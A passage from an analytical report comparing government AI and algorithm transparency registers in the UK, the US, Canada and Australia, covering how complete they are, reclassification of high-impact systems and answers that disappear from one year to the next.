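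The government does not always use its own register to count the records. In November 2025 a DSIT minister told parliament that "over 36" had been published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). This was true, but the total had passed 70 six months earlier.

### The pledge to register every identified tool

The committee did obtain a deadline. In its June 2025 reply, published in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government said DSIT aimed to publish a record by the end of the year for every in-scope tool already "identified" as of March 2025. The pledge covered departments but not arm's-length bodies. In December the Government Digital Service announced that departments had met the pledge, and that this gave "a full picture" of the use of data and algorithms in central government services.

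The pledge was too narrow to support that claim. It left out arm's-length bodies such as the prison and probation service and the Land Registry, whose tools fall under the mandate. Some arm's-length bodies had published records anyway. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, for example, has one for a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The pledge also excluded tools that departments adopted after March 2025, so its coverage was nine months out of date by the deadline.

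A bigger problem is that the pledge covers only the tools that departments have "identified". Each department has a contact who maps its tools and decides which are in scope. If that person overlooks a tool, the department can still meet the pledge in full, so a careless search makes the pledge easier to meet. The government's announcement did not include how many tools departments had identified, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly they searched. Dutch ministries also classify their own algorithms, but they at least publish the number they still have to register, which is how the education ministry's odd figures came to light.

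Tesseract counts six records each for the DWP and DSIT, more than for any other public body. The Dutch customs service alone registered 48 impactful algorithms. The definitions differ, and one British record can cover several models, so the comparison does not prove that the DWP has missed anything. But six is few for a department that pays benefits to millions of people, and it would be useful to see the list the DWP worked from.

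The committee had also asked for a compliance update within six months. DSIT's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2025) is dated 18 November, nearly eight months after the committee's report.

### A rival list from the Public Law Project

In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched its own database, the Tracking Automated Government register. It listed 41 tools at launch and 55 by October. In *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), the charity's legal director noted that the official records explained only six tools in current use. The official register therefore covered at most 15% of the charity's original list. This percentage doesn't measure compliance, because the standard was still voluntary and the charity also listed tools used by police forces and councils, but it does show how much an outsider could find that the government had not published.

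By August 2024, 83.6% of the 55 tools had come to light or become properly understandable only through freedom-of-information requests, according to figures that Stuart relays. The charity rated 38 of the tools as low in transparency and only one as high. The public could read an assessment of the effects on groups protected by equality law for about half of the tools.

The charity's investigations revealed a Home Office tool for detecting sham marriages. It sorts couples who plan to marry into "pass" and "fail", and those who fail face an investigation. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reports that a tribunal accepted there would be "some indirect discrimination". The Guardian had listed sham marriage detection among the uses of the tools that officials promised to identify. No record for this tool seems to have appeared on the official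 site, although the Home Office may have published one under a less obvious name, claimed an exemption or stopped using the tool.

The charity's list includes the DWP's pilots for detecting fraud and error in claims involving housing, undeclared partners, savings and self-employment. The DWP told parliament that only one machine learning model was live at scale, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, but the mandate also covers pilots that are still running. If a pilot ended before anyone wrote a record, the department does not have to publish one, so readers cannot tell whether a missing record is an oversight.

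The one model live at scale assesses the risk of fraud when people ask for an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. On 1 April 2025, more than a year after the mandate, a minister was still "working with colleagues" on its record, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). The DWP has since published the record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and a separate statistical assessment of the model's fairness.

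The official register is now more than twice as long as the charity's, but it may still lack many of the tools on the charity's list. That list had 55 tools in October 2023 and still had 55 in 2025, according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Keeping an outside list current requires someone to keep sending requests. In *Around the world in AI regulation*, the charity calls instead for a statutory duty to publish records, and for public bodies to tell people when automation plays a part in decisions about them. The second proposal may matter more to the people affected, who are unlikely to search a register for a tool they have never heard of.

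### Updates, retired tools and enforcement

The government recommends that teams review their records every few months. When a team submits a new version, GOV.UK displays it and archives the earlier dated versions. Teams that stop using a registered tool should change its status to "Retired", and the record stays available. Amsterdam handled its discontinued distancing monitor less well, by removing the entry from its register's home page. Keeping the UK records up to date still depends on teams remembering to contact the people who run the register.

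Tools that went out of use before anyone registered them need no record. An example is the algorithm that estimated school exam grades in 2020, which caused one of the controversies that the OECD post uses to explain why a standard is necessary.

Tracing a tool over several years may also be awkward, because teams don't have to convert old records when the template changes. In May 2025, for example, version 4 made the template more suitable for large language models and off-the-shelf products. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) gave each report a unique number, which is close to a persistent identifier but identified the report rather than the tool.

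A department that publishes nothing breaks government policy, but the policy sets no penalty. The main pressure comes through spending approval. In February 2025 the government added the records to the commitments departments must meet when they seek approval for digital spending, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported. Departments with higher-risk requests must explain how they are complying. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), however, they can answer "no" and give a reason without the request being automatically rejected. Officials also check for compliance when a department asks to spend above a certain amount on AI. These checks give departments a reason to register expensive new tools, but much less reason to register tools that are already running or that a few analysts built cheaply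 in-house.

### Do the records increase public trust?

The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust among its achievements for March 2026. It says that it "analysed published records" and that the work "provided insights" for the future, but it gives no sample, measure of trust or results. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the official home of the template, guidance and records, does not list an evaluation report either. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence on whether the records increase understanding or trust.

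The design is also puzzling, because analysts can judge whether a record is clear and complete by reading it, but to learn whether it increases trust, they have to ask its readers. Ideally the evaluators would have compared those readers with similar people who had not seen a record. They may have done something like this and left it out of a very short summary.

For an earlier public engagement study, *Complete transparency complete simplicity*, researchers asked people what they wanted from a transparency standard. Participants wanted as much information as possible made available, probably on a central website, but they expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. The study concluded that publication might slightly increase understanding and trust, and that few people would engage with the subject.

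If that is right, the register is better judged by whether it helps the specialists than by the views of the general public. The government hopes the records will answer questions people would otherwise raise through freedom-of-information requests. It could check this by comparing how many requests departments receive about algorithms before and after they publish their records.

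## The United States federal AI use case inventory

The law requires American agencies, unlike Dutch and British ones, to publish a list of the AI they use. President Trump imposed this duty by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that agencies must keep an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI, share it with other agencies and make it public.

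The duty has outlasted two changes of president. The Biden administration added detailed questions about risk, and in April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced Biden's rules but kept the inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes the instructions and combines the agencies' lists into one file.

Each entry describes a "use case", meaning a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI or plans to. Two offices that use the same product can therefore submit two entries.

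Each year, OMB issues instructions, agencies submit their entries and post the public ones on their own websites, and OMB publishes the combined file on GitHub. The 2025 cycle ran late. According to internal guidance that FedScoop obtained, agencies originally had to submit by 4 November and publish by 2 December, but the first date fell during a government shutdown. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) moved the deadlines to 22 December and 28 January 2026. The combined file followed in April 2026, so entries submitted at the December deadline were almost four months old by then.

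### What agencies can leave out

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory. Other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems. They can also leave out basic and applied research, unless they are developing the AI for their own use, have agreed to deploy it, or already use it to influence decisions about individuals.

Agencies report sensitive uses outside these exemptions to OMB but can withhold them from the public on the grounds that freedom-of-information law allows. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB prohibits agencies from withholding an entry to hide inefficiency, to avoid embarrassment, or because the public never deals with the system. The Department of Justice (2025) acknowledges withholding some law enforcement details and says it leaned towards releasing part of an entry rather than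 none.

Unlike the Dutch register, the inventory in effect has a confidential tier, which OMB reads. But it leaves out the most secretive agencies altogether. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump launched in 2025.

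### From 710 entries to 3,611

| | 2023 | 2024, first count | 2024, final count | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 710 | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Agencies with entries | 21 | 37 | 41 | 41 |
| Entries in the highest-risk category | Not asked | 227 | 351 | 445 |

There are two totals for 2024 because some agencies submitted late. The first, in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), dates from 17 December, the day after submissions were due. The 23 January 2025 version adds four agencies: Justice with 240 entries, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Those 376 entries account for the whole difference between the totals. Justice also supplied all 124 of the additional entries in the highest-risk category, which covers uses that agencies themselves classified as affecting people's rights or safety. The December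 version therefore omitted more than a third of the uses in that category.

More than a year later, Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* still used the superseded total of 1,757. It compared that total with 3,611 and reported a 105% increase. The increase from the final total was 69%.

Even 69% is a poor estimate of how much faster agencies were adopting AI. The number of entries had more than doubled since 2023. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, described this in *AI in Action* (2025) as agencies having "more than doubled their AI use", but many entries are for systems that nobody is using. The health department (HHS) reported 271 use cases for 2024, of which 104 were in operation, 16 had been retired and 151 were at earlier stages. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the 2025 entries with a known stage were pilots or not yet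 deployed.

Agencies also differ in how they divide their systems into entries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government* found that the Justice Department's 240 entries for 2024 cover about 100 to 110 distinct uses, and that the Department of Energy had listed an AI-assisted word processor three times. Some agencies told Brookings they were unsure what to report and in how much detail. A few listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses.

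The biggest distortion comes from changes in how agencies count research. NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development uses that it had previously left out. In 2024, a government clarification of what counted as research had reduced the totals for both NASA and the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's total then rose from 79 entries to 340 in 2025. Together, the two agencies account for 45% of the 2025 increase. Excluding only NASA, the inventory grew by 51%.

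Following the same agencies over time helps separate new use from new reporting. At 11 agencies that GAO followed, entries rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The inventory as a whole tripled, so much of its growth came from other agencies, including some that had not reported before. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282 at the 11 agencies. That growth is probably real, since the tools had been widely available only since late 2022. But GAO had chosen agencies that reported generative AI, and more than half of the 282 uses were still ideas, purchases or development projects.

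FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, whether the 2025 increase reflected better reporting or more use. "It's probably both and also NASA," she replied. That seems right, and the inventory does not allow a much more precise answer.

### The early audits

Compliance with the inventory requirement was poor at first. Research from 2023, cited in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published the inventories they were supposed to.

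Agencies that did report often did so badly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three reported no AI, and the other 20 listed about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use, and the other 15 inventories had some gaps or errors. Some omitted a system's stage of development or whether the entry could be made public. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

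GAO's count of 1,200 uses also exceeds the 710 in OMB's file for the following year. GAO may have counted entries that agencies never released, and definitions were changing. The discrepancy makes 710 an unreliable baseline for claims that federal AI use has grown fivefold.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security cited its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had done so, but GAO still found gaps. Many of the recommendations were still open in mid-2024.

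The inventory has improved considerably since then. For 2024 OMB published a common set of fields with definitions, and the number of agencies with entries nearly doubled. Agencies also now leave a smaller share of required answers blank. For example, the share of blank answers about whether an agency built or bought a system fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025, according to Das and colleagues. By 2025 GAO considered the data reliable enough for a general overview of reported uses.

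GAO's 2023 finding concerned errors in what agencies had reported, so it does not show what percentage of systems they had left out. Wang and colleagues, in a 2025 white paper cited by Das and colleagues, found that nearly half of the agencies' plans for complying with the 2024 rules did not explain how their inventories would be comprehensive.

### Following a system from one year to the next

The audits examined one set of inventories at a time. Das and colleagues compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 files, which contain 6,454 entries in total, to see what happens to the public record of a system when an agency describes it again the following year.

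To do this, they had to work out which entries described the same system. A persistent identifier, a code that stays with a system across releases, would have made this easy. But the 2024 file has no column for identifiers, and 704 of the 3,611 entries for 2025 lack an identifier. The codes in the 2023 and 2025 files also follow different formats.

OMB's 2025 instructions list "Use Case ID" as the first field agencies report, and an agency may not reuse a retired system's code. But the instructions also let agencies delete the column from their public inventories without giving a reason. It is hard to see what this protects, since a code such as "DHS-2408" reveals nothing sensitive about a system the agency has already named.

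Das and colleagues therefore matched entries mostly by name, in three steps:

1. They linked entries within an agency whose titles were identical, or where one long title began with the other. This gave 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025.
2. They scored the remaining combinations from 0 to 1 for similarity. The title counted for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the office within the agency for 8%. An algorithm then proposed the best set of one-to-one matches.
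3. The first author reviewed the 186 proposed pairs that scored highly enough, accepted 170 and rejected 16.

For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" became "Taxpayer 90" a year later. The titles had a similarity of 0.62, which contributed 0.45 to the total, and the descriptions had no measured similarity. The office comparison added a small amount, bringing the score to 0.51, just above the minimum of 0.48, and the reviewer accepted the pair. The reviewer rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

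Das and colleagues matched 1,332 pairs of entries between 2024 and 2025, covering 62% of the 2024 entries. They could follow only 150 systems through all three years. As a check, they also matched 2023 directly with 2025, and the results agreed for 143 of the 150 systems and conflicted for one.

That leaves 801 entries from 2024 without a match. A system that an agency had stopped using should have appeared once more, marked as retired, as 258 of the matched systems did. The unmatched systems may have been renamed or merged with others, or may no longer meet the inclusion criteria. Some belonged to agencies that disappeared from the inventory. Brookings counts nine agencies that reported for the first time in 2025, yet the total stayed at 41, so at least nine agencies from 2024 must have dropped out.

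### Fewer questions

Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over. They describe three ways each release overwrites the last. First, the questions change. The schema had ten fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

The cut from 62 fields to 36 was less drastic than it looks, because about eleven of the 2024 fields were boxes for explaining an answer of "other" or "no", and four asked for different dates in a system's life. But OMB also removed important questions, including whether a risky system could act without direct human involvement and whether documentation such as performance figures was available for review within the agency. In 2024, only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation, a weakness that the shorter inventory no longer shows.

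Other changes gave readers information about more systems, but in less detail. In 2023 agencies described their techniques in their own words, and 44.4% of entries named one. OMB did not ask about techniques in 2024. In 2025 it offered a fixed list, and 99.3% of entries named one. Readers can now count how many systems use "classical machine learning", but an agency that once wrote "regression" or named a type of neural network no longer has to be so specific.

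The new schema does have some better questions. For high-impact systems, OMB now asks whether staff have had enough training to interpret the output, and whether a fail-safe limits the harm if something goes wrong. However, agencies only have to answer the questions that apply to a given system.

### Who has to answer

Agencies answer the questions about testing, monitoring, training and appeals only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed. "High-impact" replaced two categories from 2024, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to public services.

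It is unclear how much the new definition changed. Brookings contrasts it with a 2024 standard that covered AI able to "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which sounds wider, but Das and colleagues point out that the 2024 definition also used the phrase "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this phrase makes little technical sense, because AI often informs a human decision and it can be hard to tell how much the person relied on it. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the system was part of the decision-making process.

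Most systems kept an equivalent classification.

| Category in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Of the 272 matched systems in the top category in 2024, 44 left it, or about one in six. Brookings matched entries by agency and name alone and found a similar proportion, with 32 downgraded and 175 unchanged. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement systems at the Justice Department, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats.

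An agency that puts a system in the middle category must justify the decision in writing, but it does not have to give a reason if it moves the system all the way to "not high-impact". Of the 28 systems moved to "not high-impact", 18 had no explanation, including all of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Fourteen of the 28 had previously counted as both rights-impacting and safety-impacting.

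The written justifications were often uninformative. In the middle category, 109 of the 110 entries had a justification, but there were only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, a paraphrase of the official definition, for all 32 of its entries. It described the output of one of these, LexisNexis Accurint, identically in 2024 and 2025. The department left the question about an impact assessment blank for Accurint in 2024, and the question no longer applied in 2025.

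Offices can classify the same tool differently. PATTERN predicts how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend, and officials have used it to help decide who is eligible for early release. Two Justice Department offices reported it in 2025, one as high-impact and the other as not. At least one of them must be wrong, unless they use it for very different things.

Agencies can have good reasons to remove a system's high-impact label. NASA told FedScoop that it had initially identified three systems as potentially high-impact but decided otherwise after assessing them. Agencies also had a strong incentive to remove the label, because by 3 April 2026 they had to bring high-impact systems into line with minimum risk practices or stop using them. Without the label, an agency no longer had to meet those requirements or answer the questions about them. FedScoop found that several agencies changed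 their inventories around that date, adding detail in some cases and removing the high-impact label in others.

Even agencies that kept the high-impact label often left required answers out. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required risk management information, counting answers such as "in progress" as missing. Das and colleagues found that 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 44.9%, had nothing under potential impacts, 94 of them from VA. Agencies reported having established operator training for only 18.1% of all deployed high-impact entries.

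The share of all entries in the top category fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. This drop is weaker evidence of downgrading than it looks, because NASA added hundreds of research projects and reported only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

### Answers that disappeared

An agency can also change its answer to the same question about a system that stays in the inventory. Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so that they would not mistake a change in the rules for a change in openness. The gains and losses in openness came overwhelmingly from two agencies.

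| Question | Systems compared | Answers gained | Gained at Justice | Answers lost | Lost at VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Justice left the question about personal information blank for every 2024 entry required to answer it, but left none blank in 2025. VA answered it for nearly all of its systems in 2024 but for none of 159 in 2025. A blank column across a whole department suggests a single decision or a technical fault rather than 159 separate judgements about what to disclose.

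A researcher who looked only at average field completion would miss this change. Across the whole inventory, agencies answered the question about security authorisation for 46.2% of the entries that required it in 2024 and 46.0% in 2025.

The 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, which VA uses to estimate how likely a patient is to need hospital care or to die, shows the kind of detail a reader can lose. VA listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's features. It also stated that the system involved no personally identifiable information, which is surprising for a score built from individual medical histories.

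All three answers are blank in the 2025 entry, and nothing in the inventory indicates that the system had changed. A patient group reading the 2024 entry could have asked why the model included race, or how such detailed records could avoid identifying anyone, but it would not know to ask either question from the 2025 entry alone. The 2025 entry's code is VA-24-5501, and the "24" suggests that VA assigned it for the 2024 inventory. If so, VA had a persistent identifier that would have let readers find the fuller 2024 entry, but OMB's 2024 file did not include it.

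Agencies sometimes change a substantive answer from one year to the next. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score informed how strictly the department supervised people in immigration cases. In 2024 the department identified false positives and bias as risks, listed country of origin among the model's features, and reported a process for contesting the outcome. In 2025 it identified only false positives as a risk, no longer listed country of origin, and said the law precluded an appeal. It did not explain any of these changes. The department retired the system in a July 2026 update, three months after OMB's combined file came out.

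VA also updated its own inventory after the April deadline. It completed the risk management answers for most of its systems and moved the others into categories that did not require those answers. Some of the blanks in OMB's file therefore reflected late paperwork, and Das and colleagues' figures do not show VA's final position.

Missing answers are hard for readers to interpret because they can have several causes. OMB may have dropped the question, the agency may have reclassified the system or left the field blank, or the system may have changed. Das and colleagues want the public files to distinguish a blank from a pending update, a withheld answer and a question that no longer applies. They also want agencies to explain every reclassification, and OMB to keep old answers visible beside new ones. The identifier should be the easiest of these reforms, because agencies already have to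 supply one.

### Copilot and other common tools

OMB has moved much of the government's everyday AI out of the individual entries. In 2024 each entry included a question about whether the system was a common commercial product for one of 19 tasks. For 2025 OMB decided that reporting every such use separately was impracticable, so agencies now state on a second form whether they use commercial AI for any of 20 tasks, such as summarising long reports, drafting documents, writing code and sorting email. They must still report high-impact uses individually.

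There is a good case for this, because the interesting systems would be harder to find in an inventory with a separate entry for every office that uses AI to summarise meetings. The Dutch register already has this problem to some extent, with many entries for the same anonymisation software.

But the second form contains very little. Of the 45 agencies in the 2025 file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, and OMB did not ask them what data it handled or who checked its output. An agency can give the same answer whether ten people use Copilot or ten thousand do. This leaves the most widely used AI in the federal government among the least described, which is a serious gap. An OMB official told an audience in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

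The change also makes trends harder to interpret. The share of agencies reporting that they used commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Use surely grew, but some of the rise may have occurred because ticking a box once for a whole agency is much easier than writing an entry.

Copilot still appears in the main file. Government Executive found 102 individual entries that involved some version of it, presumably because agencies had built something more specific on top of it or chose to report it separately. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* goes further than OMB requires and gives estimated licence numbers for its common tools. If every agency did that, readers could at least see the scale of use, though not how often employees use the tools. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) tries to measure that frequency by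 looking for signs of AI-written text in public documents. It acknowledges that inventories are more reliable and detailed, but they are less likely to show which offices routinely write with AI.

### Who has used the inventory

Despite its faults, the inventory has attracted capable readers. GAO used it for its 2025 report on generative AI, which Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey requested. Congress was therefore using information that it had required agencies to publish through the Advancing American AI Act, which Peters had introduced.

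Researchers have used the inventory to find duplication as well as risk. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 12 different licence plate readers and nine systems for transcribing audio and video within the Department of Justice. It argued that separate purchases were wasting money and making it harder for investigators to share information. This use of the inventory has little to do with public trust, and the department could have found the same duplication from its own list.

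Civil society groups have focused on gaps in the inventories. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nextgov/FCW that the 2024 inventories reflected both more AI and better documentation, but that agencies gave limited information about how they assessed risk, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies report over 1,700 AI use cases*. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* examined the Treasury's inventory and asked for a visible edit history. The paper points out that a GAO report had relied on a version from June of the previous year, so even official auditors can work from old copies.

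Reporters use the entries to find stories. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required assessments of bias, safety and performance. FedScoop found two tools at a health department agency that search for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Government Executive found 25 mentions of Anthropic's model Claude, mostly at the State Department and HHS. When the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, those entries showed where some of the disruption would occur.

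Volunteers have preserved a copy of the 2024 files, downloaded in February 2025, in the Data Rescue Project's *Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Such copies matter when a later release contains less than an earlier one.

*Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie and colleagues, 2026) may be the most ambitious outside use of the inventory, and Das and colleagues describe it as the closest precedent for their own work. Lurie and colleagues, including Friedler, matched the 2024 inventory with the 2025 one and compared it with two other kinds of federal disclosure, system-of-records notices and information collection requests. The notices tell the public what files an agency keeps on individuals. In the requests, agencies ask OMB for permission to gather information from the public, for example through a new form.

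Each source can fill gaps in the others. An inventory entry may describe what a model does, while a records notice describes the personal files the model draws on. Comparing the sources could also reveal possible omissions from the inventory, such as an AI system that is mentioned in a notice but has no inventory entry. However, Lurie and colleagues found it difficult to track systems across the three sources. The disclosures share no common identifier, some describe a whole programme where others describe a single tool, and the inventory is updated only once a year.

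## Public disclosures in Canada, Australia and Germany

In Canada, a central department compiled the federal register from documents the government already had. Australian agencies each publish a general statement about AI on their own websites. Germany has platforms where organisations can voluntarily present their systems, but no national register.

### Canada's register

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for Canadian federal departments, published the country's first federal AI register on 28 November 2025. The register lists 409 systems in 42 institutions and excludes AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

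The main sources were impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions, an inventory of government services, and "personal information banks", which describe the personal data institutions hold. Departments then validated the data. The Government of Canada (2025) calls the result a "minimum viable product" for gathering feedback, and says some entries are incomplete because the information came from different sources at different times.

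This is a quick way to build a register, but it could easily miss a system that nobody had asked about or assessed, unless the system's department noticed the omission. There are more than 200 federal organisations, and readers cannot tell which of those missing from the register have no AI. Central compilation may also weaken the disciplining effect that Nieuwenhuizen found in the Netherlands, because checking a list takes less thought than writing an entry.

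*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees to use. Many of these are office tools that search, summarise or translate documents. But systems that employees use can also affect other people. Border officers, for example, use a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 personal information banks, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the results, so a traveller cannot learn whether a flag obliges an officer to act or is only a hint.

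Das and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the register. Entries rarely covered how staff learn to interpret a system's output or when they can overrule it. Many did not mention that the system could make mistakes. Descriptions of pilots tended to be more candid about uncertainty than those of established tools. The entry for software that verifies identity documents, for example, has only the phrase "when certain criteria are met" to suggest that it might not always work. About a quarter of entries (24.4%) did not specify what data the system used.

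Das and colleagues argue that these gaps make AI look like reliable equipment rather than part of a decision that someone could contest. Another, more mundane explanation is that staff put together a rough first version from paperwork written for other purposes. Most of the gaps come from the register's structure. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Scassa counts 23 data categories, counting French and English versions separately. They include the supplier, the system's status and whether users are notified, but none is dedicated to staff training or human oversight.

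In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada committed to publishing a register with information on how models were trained, how institutions check quality and what they do about bias. The register's first version falls well short of that commitment.

### Impact assessments and the next version

Canada has a separate disclosure duty that should fill some of these gaps. Since 2019, a Treasury Board directive has required federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment when they deploy an automated decision system, and to publish the results. The assessment covers the system's likely effects on rights and fairness, which readers of the register would often want to know.

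However, the register and the assessments are poorly connected. Scassa notes that only some assessments are on the government's open data portal, and suggests that the register should link to them. Das and colleagues cite an outside list of 303 automated tools, kept at Western University in Ontario, of which only 4% (about 12) had a public government assessment. The directive may not apply to every tool on the list, so this figure is not a compliance rate. But it does mean that a reader who finds a worrying entry in the register will probably not find an assessment for it.

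Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook when it processes visas, study permits and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about the tool for years. Das and colleagues found no system of that name in Canada's register. The department may have listed it under another name, or may not consider it AI.

The government has been working on a replacement rather than updating the first version, whose catalogue record lists its update frequency as "not_planned". It consulted the public between January and March 2026. By June, according to the Government of Canada, a draft of the second version was on schedule to be published by the end of the year. It does not seem to have come out by early December, so the public list is now a year old. At launch, 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production, and many of those in development have probably left that stage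 since.

Each Canadian entry has a unique identifier, unlike those in the American inventory for 2024. Keeping these identifiers in the second version would be useful. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has promised that institutions will update the second version regularly, but Scassa points out that the government still has to decide how often.

It will also have to decide which uses of generative AI to register. Scassa suggests distinguishing occasional from systematic use. An official who once asks a chatbot to summarise a report might not need an entry, but a tribunal that routinely summarises evidence this way should have one. This distinction would bring some consequential uses of ordinary office software into the register, but someone would have to notice when occasional use became routine.

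### Australia's transparency statements

Most Australian federal agencies have had to publish an "AI transparency statement" since February 2025. Agencies must describe in general terms how they use and govern AI, but they do not have to list individual systems. The government policy that requires the statements has no penalties. It exempts defence and intelligence bodies, and only encourages public bodies with a separate legal identity to follow it.

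Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether people could find the statements six months after the deadline. They work with ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. There was no public list of statements, or even of the agencies that had to write one, so the researchers searched in two ways:

1. They wrote code that repeatedly searched Google for statements on government websites. The first attempt produced the text of 29 statements, and a refined version found 110 links.
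2. They took a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of them to websites, and searched each site both automatically and by hand. This found 101 links and, in their view, was more reliable.

After the researchers published early results, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, sent them a list of 92 bodies. They understood that the agency considered all 92 compliant. The list included a health agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers could not find a website or statement for it. The list omitted 23 bodies that had published statements, and the researchers could not see why the policy would not apply to most of them.

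With the additions from this list, the researchers had 110 statements to read. They found no statement for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the Reserve Bank, the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Australian Human Rights Commission. If the policy applied to all 30, coverage would be at most 79%. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 30 are probably out of scope and others may have statements that are hard to find. The researchers initially missed the weather bureau's statement, possibly because it was on a test version of a new website.

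The contents varied greatly.

| What the researchers found | Statements, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| The agency was not using AI | 14 |
| Unclear whether the agency was using AI | 5 |
| No mention of having appointed an accountable official | 11 |
| Official mentioned, but no role or contact details | 7 |
| Nothing about human oversight | 14 |
| Official wording about effects on the public repeated or paraphrased | 19 |

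The result in the last row is partly due to the standard that agencies have to follow. It includes a question about uses where the public may interact directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The Treasury answered that it did not use AI in this way. That could mean that the public never deals with its AI, that the effects are small, or that the effects are large but a person checks the output. Anyone counting completed fields would mark this answer as complete. Weatherall and colleagues recommend splitting the question into three.

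They found the statements most useful when agencies described specific systems. IP Australia, for example, explained that the public deals directly with its fully automated trade mark checker. The federal police, by contrast, wrote about exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean anything from cleaning up a recording to predicting who might commit a crime.

A new version of the policy, from December 2025, requires agencies to keep a register of the AI uses it covers, name someone responsible for each use, and assess each one annually. Agencies do not have to describe any of this in their public statements. Similarly, according to Scassa, Ontario's ministries report their uses of AI to a central ministry every year, but the reports are not public. Both governments thus collect much of the information that a public register would need.

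### Automated decisions that may not count as AI

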